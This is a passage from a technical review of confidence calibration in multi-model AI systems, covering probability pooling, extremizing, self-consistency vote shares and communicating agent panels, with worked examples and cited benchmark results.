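Reconsidering also raised the agent's confidence, often more in failed runs than in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to successful runs starting with high confidence, which left little room for an increase, and partly to agents' reasoning making them more confident in a wrong plan. Confidence after reconsideration therefore needs its own calibration test. In another test on ALFWorld, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 made the agent reconsider more often, which increased model calls from 1,000 to 2,097 and the success rate from 87.9% to 92.1%.

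Once a monitor acts on its forecasts, it also changes the data available for testing them. If it stops every run with a forecast below 30%, nobody learns how those runs would have ended. Lin and colleagues recommend switching the interventions off while measuring calibration, or correcting for the selection. To measure the advantage of interrupting runs, a developer could interrupt a random half of those the monitor flags and compare the results with the half that continued. Letting flagged runs continue is harmless in a simulation like ALFWorld, but it may be too risky when the agent has access to real files or customers.

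## Averaging the probabilities of several models

A composed system can also put the same question to several models and average their probabilities. If two models give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the system reports 0.8. Statisticians call this kind of average a linear pool:

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The pool's Brier score is never worse than the average score of its members. But calibrated members don't produce a calibrated pool. Their average is usually underconfident, by an amount that depends on how much information the members share.

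### Two forecasters who both say 80%

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and two forecasters each get a signal about it that is right 80% of the time. Each forecaster reports 0.8 if its signal indicates that the claim is true and 0.2 if it indicates that the claim is false, so both are calibrated. When both report 0.8, the average is 0.8.

If the signals err independently, both are right with probability 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong with probability 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 68% of cases and are right in 94.1% of those (0.64 / 0.68), so the average of 0.8 is about 14 points too low.

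If both forecasters see the same signal, the second report adds no information and 0.8 is correct. If they see the same signal half the time and independent signals otherwise, the correct probability is 0.857. The average is 0.8 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which adjustment is right.

The correct combined probability also depends on how the forecasters' information is independent. The signals above are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes a different kind of independence, in which each forecaster knows one of two unrelated factors and the outcome depends on their sum. If both factors have a standard normal distribution and both forecasters report 0.8, the paper's formula gives a correct probability of 0.991.

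### Why averaging breaks calibration

Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that averaging two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity always gives an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting extended the result to yes-or-no events in 2010, and their 2011 paper covers both cases. The theorem requires that the individual forecasts are calibrated and differ at least some of the time, and that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The averaged forecast is then too spread out, which for a yes-or-no event means it is underconfident.

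For the Brier score, there is a short proof that also gives the size of the error. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures the disagreement among the members. For a yes-or-no event it is

D = Σ wᵢwⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ)², summed over all pairs of members.

Disagreement among the members, measured by D, lowers the pool's Brier score to D below the members' average. It also pulls the pool's probability p towards the middle, which raises the pool's expected score to D above the members' average expected score. The expected score, p(1 − p) for the pool, is the average score a forecast would get if its probability were correct. If the members are calibrated, their actual and expected scores are equal on average, so the pool's actual score is lower than its expected score by twice the average of D. These two scores would have to be equal on average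 for the pool to be calibrated, which is possible only if the members never disagree.

In the example with independent signals, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.16 and the average disagreement is 0.029. The pool's actual score is 0.131, which is better than the 0.189 expected from its own probabilities, so the pool is underconfident. This result is an average over all forecasts, and a pool can still be overconfident at particular probability values.

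*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that a plain average is exactly right in some situations, such as when it is uncertain which of several alternative cases applies. Suppose the document system finds two versions of a fund's rules, each equally likely to be in force. If the answer "10%" has a probability of 0.95 under one version and 0.05 under the other, the correct probability is the average, 0.5. The theorem doesn't apply here because each number is a probability under one version, not a calibrated forecast over all questions.

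### An ensemble's confidence in its own answer

When a question has several possible answers, the models may also prefer different ones. Wu and Gales studied this case in deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. The developer of a deep ensemble trains several neural networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities.

When an ensemble averages its networks' probabilities, its confidence is never higher than their average confidence, because no network gives the ensemble's answer a higher probability than its own top answer. Suppose one network gives answer X a probability of 0.7 and answer Y 0.3, while another gives X 0.4 and Y 0.6. The ensemble chooses X with a confidence of 0.55, although the networks' confidence in their own top answers averages 0.65.

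If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. If the ensemble were calibrated too, it could not be more accurate than its average member. But ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is usually underconfident.

Wu and Gales tested this in 2021 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They used temperature scaling on the networks before averaging or on the average afterwards:

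| Network design | Ensemble accuracy | ECE, no scaling | ECE, members scaled | ECE, average scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5% | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Scaling the average was at least as good every time, but the difference was clearly larger than the noise only for LeNet. A further test combined the four designs after calibrating each one. The combination had an ECE of 0.022, and scaling it again lowered this to 0.012. Calibrating each design had therefore not fully calibrated the combination, although the remaining error was small.

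### Why ensembles are known for good calibration

Many researchers report that ensembles improve calibration, and *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), which combines the answers of several language models, treats this as an established fact about neural networks. This is consistent with the theorem because neural networks are usually overconfident to begin with. In terms of the Brier score, Krüger's results imply that

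overconfidence of the pool = average overconfidence of the members − 2 × average disagreement.

Suppose the two forecasters with independent signals report 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Their signals are still right only 80% of the time, so each forecaster is overconfident by 15 points. When they agree, their average is 0.95 or 0.05, and they are right 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, their average is 0.5, which is also correct. The average is therefore almost perfectly calibrated. Recalibrating each forecaster to 0.8 and 0.2 first would have made the average underconfident by 14 points when they agree.

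Members that rarely disagree can't correct each other in this way, which limits what a system can gain by running one model repeatedly. In *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025), averaging up to 30 runs of the same prompt lowered ECE only from 0.22 to 0.17 on a data set of about 600 transcripts.

Training several versions of a model may not help much either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) tested ensembles that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. ECE fell on two data sets, but the change was not statistically significant on two others. All members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer, so their predictions were highly correlated. The paper suggests that this correlation limited the gains.

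Using models from different developers should produce more disagreement, but these models are also trained on much of the same text. A 2026 study by Aitchison and colleagues, cited by Peng, Luo and colleagues, found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated. It also found that somewhat weaker models with more varied forecasts sometimes added more to an ensemble.

### Recalibrating after pooling

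The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the average itself, which doesn't require knowing how much information the models share. But the recalibration map depends on which models are in the group. Adding a model changes how much the models disagree, so the developer should then fit the map again.

Calibrating the members first can still be worthwhile because a very overconfident model can dominate an average even when it is no more accurate than the others, as Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*. They separately calibrated two image or text classifiers, one trained in the standard way and one trained to cope with unfamiliar data, and then averaged their probabilities. Over 11 data sets, the averaged probabilities gave the right answer on 74.5% of unfamiliar cases, compared with 65.2% and 72.3% for the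 two models alone. Calibrating the members can therefore make the average more accurate, and recalibrating the average afterwards corrects its confidence.

The beta-transformed pool fits the weights and the map together. Gneiting and Ranjan write it as

p = B(w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ; α, β),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, an increasing curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on α and β. With both set to 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With both set to 3, it turns 0.8 into 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is almost exactly the correction that two independent signals require. If α and β differ, the curve can also raise or lower probabilities near 0.5.

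Gneiting and Ranjan tested the method on three simulated, calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity. Each forecast used some shared information and some of its own. With 500 cases for fitting and 500 for testing, the best single forecast had a log score of 1.992, the linear pool 1.922 and the beta-transformed pool 1.886 (lower is better). The linear pool was clearly too spread out, and the transformation removed nearly all of this error. However, the linear pool alone gave about two thirds of the total improvement over the best single forecast.

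*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison for language models. It used forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and combined 1,121 pairs of models. The Brier score of a simple average is always better than the mean of its two members' scores, but it matched or beat the better member's score in only 66% of pairs. A weighted sum with weights fitted on past questions did so in 96%. In 69% of pairs, the fitted sum also had an ECE no higher than that of the strongest single model, which was never part of the pair. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), achieved this in 28%.

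These results seem to contradict *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), which reviews 50 years of research, mostly on forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and concludes that equal weights are hard to beat. Part of the explanation may be that Peng and colleagues did not require the fitted weights to add up to 1. If both weights are 0.4, two forecasts of 0.5 become 0.4, so the fitted sum can also correct forecasts that are too high overall. Fitted log-odds weights can't do this because they leave forecasts of 0.5 unchanged. They matched the strongest model's ECE in only 26% of pairs. But Peng and colleagues found in a control experiment that recalibrating the individual models could not generally explain why pairs of weaker models matched or beat the strongest one.

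Combining more than two models brought little further benefit. The models fell into 16 overlapping groups, with all the models in a group having answered the same questions. The best pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model's Brier score in 11 groups, the best set of three did so in 12, and the best sets of four and five each did so in 11. Since the researchers picked the best combination on the test questions, a developer who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

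### Pushing the average away from 50%

A developer without labelled cases might move every average further from 0.5, which forecasters call extremizing. The usual method averages the models' log-odds, multiplies the result by a factor γ, and converts it back to a probability. Two forecasts of 0.8 stay at 0.8 when γ = 1 and become 0.941 when γ = 2, which is the correct value for two independent signals and an even prior. In 2014, studies by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues found that factors above 1 improved the scores of combined human forecasts in forecasting tournaments.

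If the forecasters share their errors, however, extremizing makes the forecast worse. The table gives the Brier scores for the two forecasters with 80% signals:

| Method | Independent signals | Same signal half the time | Same signal always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Extremized with γ = 2 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.180 |
| Correct probability | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.160 |

Extremizing gains 0.014 when the signals are independent and loses 0.020 when they are the same. The plain average is better once the forecasters share a signal more than about 40% of the time. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this mistake, because extremizing never moves a probability across 0.5. Tammet and colleagues make the same point about pooling rules in general. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.55, the average of log-odds gives 0.57, and the formula for independent evidence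 gives 0.63. All three lead to the same yes-or-no decision.

Two tests on language models had opposite results with the same extremizing factor, √3 or about 1.73, which turns 0.8 into 0.917. It worked well for *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system that searches for information and combines several forecasts. In hindsight, a factor of 2.27 would have been best there, but only modestly better. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), √3 worsened the Brier score of an ensemble average from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Language models may also need extremizing because they hedge, giving probabilities too close to 0.5 even before averaging. Hedging and shared information both vary between systems, so a factor that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another.

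Fitting the factor to labelled cases is safer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) did this with 30 pairs of small open models on five benchmarks. The models in each pair answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. Each kept its new answer only if its confidence had risen enough. When the two final answers agreed, the system added the log-odds of the two confidences, as if they were independent evidence.

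Although the researchers had calibrated the confidences beforehand, the combined confidence was too high. They then multiplied the summed log-odds by a fitted number w. A w of 1 treats the confidences as independent evidence, and a w of 0.5 gives the plain average of the log-odds. The fitted value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, two models that both report 0.8 get a combined confidence of 0.858, almost the same as for the forecasters who share a signal half the time. ECE fell from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence. Models that haven't read each other's reasoning may share less information, so a panel of separate models could need a larger w.

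Extremizing also assumes that the event has a prior probability of about 50%. Many composed systems succeed far less often than that. Suppose a system solves 10% of its tasks, and two calibrated models with independent evidence each give a particular solution a 30% chance of being correct. Both have found evidence in its favor, since 30% is well above the base rate. With a prior of π, Tammet and colleagues' formula for this case is

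combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π,

where each o is the odds p / (1 − p). This gives a probability of 62%. Extremizing around 50% with γ = 2 gives 16%, so it moves the forecast in the wrong direction. A developer who extremizes should therefore measure each forecast's distance from the system's base rate and not from 50%.

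## Votes and agreement as a measure of confidence

Averaging requires a probability from every model, but many systems collect only answers. They ask one model the same question several times, or several models once each, and return the most common answer. Researchers call the version with one model self-consistency. It often raises accuracy, and the vote share, the fraction of samples or models that gave the winning answer, can be used as a measure of confidence. If 14 of 20 samples give the answer "10%", the system reports 70% confidence.

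### What the vote share estimates

As the number of samples grows, the vote share of the model's most common answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. This probability can be very different from the probability that the answer is right.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong answers. On another question, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%. With many samples, the vote is almost always right on the first question and wrong on the second. The winning answer's share of the vote is near 60% on the first and near 70% on the second. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the vote share would have an ECE of 0.55. Its AUROC would be zero, because every wrong answer would have higher confidence than every right one.

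The mathematics behind this is in Li and Long (2026), *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. The vote margin of a question is

Δ = p(y) − p(a),

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives the right answer, y, and p(a) is the probability of its most common wrong answer, a. If the margin is positive, the chance that a vote over b samples goes wrong is at most

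(m − 1)e^(−bs), where s = −ln(1 − (√p(y) − √p(a))²)

and m is the number of possible answers. If the margin is negative, the chance that the right answer wins is at most e^(−bs). With 50 samples, the vote on the first question goes wrong less than once in a million times, and the right answer wins the second at most 1.3% of the time.

On a given question, more samples push the chance that the winning answer is right towards 0 or 1, while its vote share settles at a value such as 60% or 70%. A 70% share is calibrated only if the leading answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has that share. This depends on the mix of questions, and the voting procedure does not ensure it.

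Questions with a negative margin can be common. Li and Long had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt 500 problems from the MATH benchmark nine times each. A wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of the problems. The researchers stopped every attempt at 1,024 tokens, which probably made both models look worse on problems with long solutions.

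The vote share also depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature, neither of which affects the model's knowledge. A single sample always has a share of 100%. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the winner's share averages 76% over three samples and 70% over five. Lowering the temperature also raises the share, because it makes the model's likeliest tokens more probable. A model that answers directly with one of two letters, and gives the likelier one 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, will give it 84% of the time at 0.5. With many samples, the same letter wins at both temperatures, so its chance of being right is unchanged.

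### Independent voters and repeated samples

The vote share can also be far too low. Suppose ten people judge true-or-false claims with 70% accuracy each, their errors are independent, and half of the claims are true. When seven people say "true" and three say "false", the odds that the claim is true are (0.7/0.3)⁷ × (0.3/0.7)³, or about 30 to 1. The probability is therefore about 97%, 27 points above the 70% vote share.

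Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this kind of underconfidence on average across 39 data sets labeled by human annotators. They also proved that, with an unlimited number of independent voters, the vote share can be calibrated only if the average voter is always right. Otherwise, on a true-or-false question, the share settles at the voters' average accuracy, say 70%, while the majority is practically always right.

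The 1979 Dawid-Skene method estimates how often each voter errs and then combines the votes as independent evidence, much like the calculation above. On the 39 data sets it tended to be overconfident, and its average ECE was 13.6%, compared with 12.0% for the vote share. It did much better on the six data sets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, where its ECE was 5.4%, compared with 12.3% for the vote share.

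The theorem assumes that voters are independent once the true answer is fixed. Repeated samples from one model are independent only once the question is fixed, and if a question misleads the model, most of the samples will be wrong. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, and it is right on 70% of questions. The vote share is then always 100%, which overstates the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

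### Agreement and accuracy on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of repeated sampling. It analyzes 265,000 samples that 53 students collected for an assignment in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples for each question. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

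In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the winning answer was right more often when agreement was higher. The connection was fairly weak, however, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. These are the results for GPQA:

| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy of the vote | ECE | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
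| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

In every row, the ECE almost equals the gap between average agreement and accuracy, so the vote share exceeded accuracy at nearly every level. For GPT-4.1, high agreement also barely helped identify correct answers. Of its answers with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%), compared with 52% of all its answers. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the same threshold lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

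The classroom data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, which would make justified agreement look like overconfidence. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 questions, with recorded versions, a fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. Average agreement was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini, and both models got 48% right. ECE was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for mini, but 48 questions are too few to establish that difference. The evidence that both models were overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that the larger one was more overconfident.

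GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before it answers. Ding also drew ten samples per question from three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had 94% average agreement, 58% accuracy and an ECE of 0.35, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 63% accuracy and an ECE of 0.24. The difference in accuracy between these two models is only about two questions, and Ding could not control the sampling temperature, but overconfidence of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

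Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation with the classroom data, stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 20 without raising the error rate. This makes sense because once an answer has a large lead, further votes are unlikely to change the winner, even if that answer is wrong.

### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

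Samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model favors that answer, as in the example with a 70% share, or because the samples in a run influence each other or share some further cause. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by estimating the model's preferences on each question from other runs of that question. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared the agreement in simulated and real runs where a wrong answer won.

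The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on GPQA and AIME for five open models that used the same procedure. Repeated samples from these models therefore behave like independent draws from a fixed set of preferences, as the vote-margin result assumes. In the classroom data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Preferences that vary from run to run could account for the rest. The students' different prompts are a plausible cause of such variation, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the models.

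On multiple-choice questions, a model's samples may agree partly because the model prefers certain positions. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's winning answer kept the same content for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose the letter D about 15% of the time, whatever it stood for, although it was right 25% of the time in the original order. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%. A preference for certain letters shouldn't cause such a drop, because the right answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters. Chance or some memory of the original order may have contributed. Shuffling the options between samples would at least keep a preference for a letter from counting as agreement on an answer.

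Different models share wrong answers too. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 questions they both got wrong (67%), compared with the 31% expected by chance from their usual choices. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was ten of 14 (71%), compared with 38%. All four models got six of the 46 shared questions wrong, though a faulty answer key could explain some of these. Kim and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Votes from different developers' models are therefore not independent. The coding agents that agreed on predictions of success and were usually wrong also showed this.

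### When voting lowers accuracy

When the margin is negative, voting also does worse than a single sample. In the example with a 70% share, a single sample would still be right 30% of the time.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved, though fewer, tended to change by more than those that got worse. Before analyzing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna correctly predicted that voting would lower the chance of a right answer on at least a third of them for both models.

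Agreement didn't show where voting would do harm. On the questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's winning answer was right more often on questions with low agreement. Its accuracy on this benchmark is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its agreement may reflect little more than a bias toward certain letters or phrases.

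Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over all 64. For both models, the rule needed about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points. As in the classroom data, using agreement reduced computing but did not improve the answers.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

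Current models usually reason before answering, so it matters whether reasoning changes how often their answers agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning off leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any consistent difference must come from the reasoning. Comparing different models can't isolate this effect because they also differ in size and training.

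The study measures how alike the wrong answers are with a collision index. If n samples for a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If three of five wrong samples give 12 and the other two give 15, the index is (6 + 2) / 20, or 0.4.

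Whether the wrong answers agree with each other affects both the result of a vote and its confidence. Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the other five all differ from each other, the right answer wins with 38% of the votes. If those five all give the same answer, that wrong answer wins with 63%, so the system is more confident than it was when the right answer won.

Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. Each cell shows the average index with reasoning and then without it:

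| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51, 0.38 | 0.49, 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26, 0.14 | 0.19, 0.10 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.59, 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.77, 0.59 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Ten independent coin flips would all come up heads about once in 1,000 tries, but the evidence here is weaker because the comparisons share two models and five benchmarks.

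The table also compares different sets of problems, because the index is defined only for problems where a model makes at least two errors. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, that was 25 problems with reasoning and 117 without. The 25 may be unusually hard, and errors on hard problems could be more likely to share the same wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. This is the study's best evidence that reasoning itself makes errors more alike.

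On the mathematics benchmarks, reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence because a more accurate model makes fewer errors, so it would produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors were just as scattered.

### Why voting still helps reasoning models

Voting over eight samples instead of using one closed at least as much of the gap to 100% accuracy for four reasoning models as for four models without reasoning, although voting should help less if errors are more alike. On MATH-500, both groups closed a quarter of the gap. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they were already at about 95% with one sample. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models closed 16% of the gap, compared with 9% for the others.

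Althoubi attributes this to two opposing effects. When most samples are right, the right answer wins the vote however the errors are distributed, so the distribution matters only on problems where fewer than half are right. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the share fell in all ten comparisons. On these problems, similar errors should make it harder for the right answer to win. It won on 9.8% of them for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so the harm from similar errors is much less certain than the benefit from fewer errors.

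The vote share separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, the vote share's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On the other benchmarks combined, it was 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without. The larger model showed the same pattern. However, the vote share did better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks when each was considered separately.

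Althoubi attributes Bahuguna's results to similar errors. But the two models in those tests are not reasoning models, so something other than reasoning must have concentrated their errors. A vote fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, which can happen without a reasoning mode.

Low AUROCs on multiple-choice questions also have a simpler cause. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. With accuracy a and a chance rate of c, such a model knows a fraction K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers, and no confidence signal can have an AUROC above

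K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

On GPQA, the vote share of Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.605. But the model was right on only 38.6% of the questions, and at that accuracy the formula gives a limit of 0.735, because more than half of the right answers would have been lucky guesses.

### Weighting the votes by confidence

A system could give more weight to the samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, using signals such as token probabilities, output length and the number of hedging words, on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 comparisons with plain voting. None showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Even before correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

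Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting gained an average of 0.6 points on AIME (90 problems) and 0.15 points on MATH-500. With only eight samples, a weighted vote has few chances to change the result. The tests did not cover methods that discard low-confidence samples.

The answer tokens of Bahuguna's Qwen model help explain why token confidence failed as a weight for votes. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next option. Michael and colleagues found that the probability of an answer token mostly reflects the reasoning written before it. Across all questions, right answers had somewhat higher token confidence than wrong ones, but this was not true among samples for the same question,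 which are the only samples a weighted vote compares.

### Panels whose members communicate

In many composed systems, models read each other's answers before they vote. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, formed panels from 20 agents, each of which combined one of four open models with one of five prompts. They tested the panels on five benchmarks with five communication patterns:

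- Independent agents answer without seeing each other's work.
- In a debate, all agents answer, read the other answers and answer again.
- In a chain, each agent sees all the earlier answers.
- In a hub, one agent sees the answers of all the others.
- In a tree, answers pass upwards, and each agent above the lowest level sees two of them.

In every pattern, the most common answer wins. Among the 25 combinations, that answer's share of the vote sometimes understated and sometimes overstated the chance that it was right. The share was too low when independent agents solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, because wrong agents gave many different answers and the right answer could win with a modest share. It was too high when a chain of agents answered questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, because agents adopted wrong answers from those before them. In those chains,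 32% of the agents that were right on their own became wrong, while 9% of those that were wrong became right.

The average accuracy of individual agents in the TruthfulQA chains still rose by 0.6 points, because more agents had started out wrong than right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no problem. On GSM8K, communication mostly helped. After a debate, 55% of the agents that had been wrong were right, and only 6% of those that had been right were wrong.

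Communication between agents can make calibration better or worse. Averaged over the benchmarks, the vote share had an ECE of 18.0% with independent agents, compared with 14.6% after a debate, 14.8% in a tree, 17.6% with a hub and 19.5% in a chain. By bringing agents into agreement, a debate can raise a vote share that was too low, just as averaging can correct overconfident models.

Huang and colleagues also examined which agents tend to succeed and fail together. Even without communication, two agents with different models and prompts had an average correlation of about 0.35. Connecting the agents in a chain added 0.18, and having them debate added 0.12. Using the same prompt added only 0.01, so varying the prompts did little to make the agents' errors independent. Sharing a model added 0.10 but explained practically none of the variation between pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an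 effect of that size.

### Recalibrating a panel's vote share

Simple recalibration removed more than half of the calibration error:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vote share | 18.0% | 0.728 |
| Platt scaling | 8.2% | 0.728 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7% | 0.717 |
| Curve fitting followed by binning | 7.0% | 0.726 |
| Regression on features of the disagreement | 7.1% | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6% | 0.836 |

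Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, a method that represents the panel as a graph in which each agent is a point. The connections record which agents could see each other's answers and how often they were right or wrong together on similar training questions. A second graph represents the same agents answering the same question independently. A neural network compares the two graphs and estimates the probability that the winning answer is right. A panel whose members communicate therefore has to answer every question a second time without communicating.

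The method improves discrimination much more than calibration, and most of the gain in discrimination comes from two benchmarks. Compared with the regression on disagreement features, its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.90 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 0.64 to 0.78 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 on GSM8K. The comparison with independent agents, which gives the method its name, contributes little to the gain. A version with only the first graph had an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the second raised it to 0.819, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

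BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 quite different tasks, and the network receives a numerical summary of each agent's answer. It may therefore have learned to recognize the task and how often panels succeed at it, without learning much about how the agents influence each other. Giving the simpler methods the task's name would show how much of the network's gain over them remains.

CAGE-CAL generalized well to communication patterns missing from its training data, with an ECE of 6.6%, compared with 15.8% for the regression on disagreement features. Developers who expect to change how their agents communicate therefore have more reason to use it than those with a fixed design, who can get most of the improvement in ECE from simple recalibration.

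### Where agreement is well calibrated

On some tasks, the raw vote share is already close to calibrated. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.076 on MATH and 0.044 on TriviaQA, using ten samples per question from open models. Each benchmark had at most 1,000 questions, so chance alone could explain a good part of the TriviaQA figure.

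The type of question probably contributes to this. A model that can't answer a trivia question may generate a different wrong answer each time, which keeps the vote share low. On a multiple-choice question with plausible wrong options, several samples can pick the same wrong one. But the benchmark alone does not determine calibration. In Huang and colleagues' panels, the vote share had an ECE of 11.4% on TriviaQA and was often too low.

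How well a vote share is calibrated can also depend on who votes. Singer and colleagues had people and language models judge whether the first sentence implies the second in the same 800 pairs. The human annotators' vote share was too low, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9%, while the vote share of a group of 11 language models had an ECE of about 2%. Shared errors may explain the difference. The vote share is too low when voters err independently and too high when they all make the same errors, so at some level of dependence in between it will be about right. Adding models that are more alike, or less alike, could therefore make the calibration worse.

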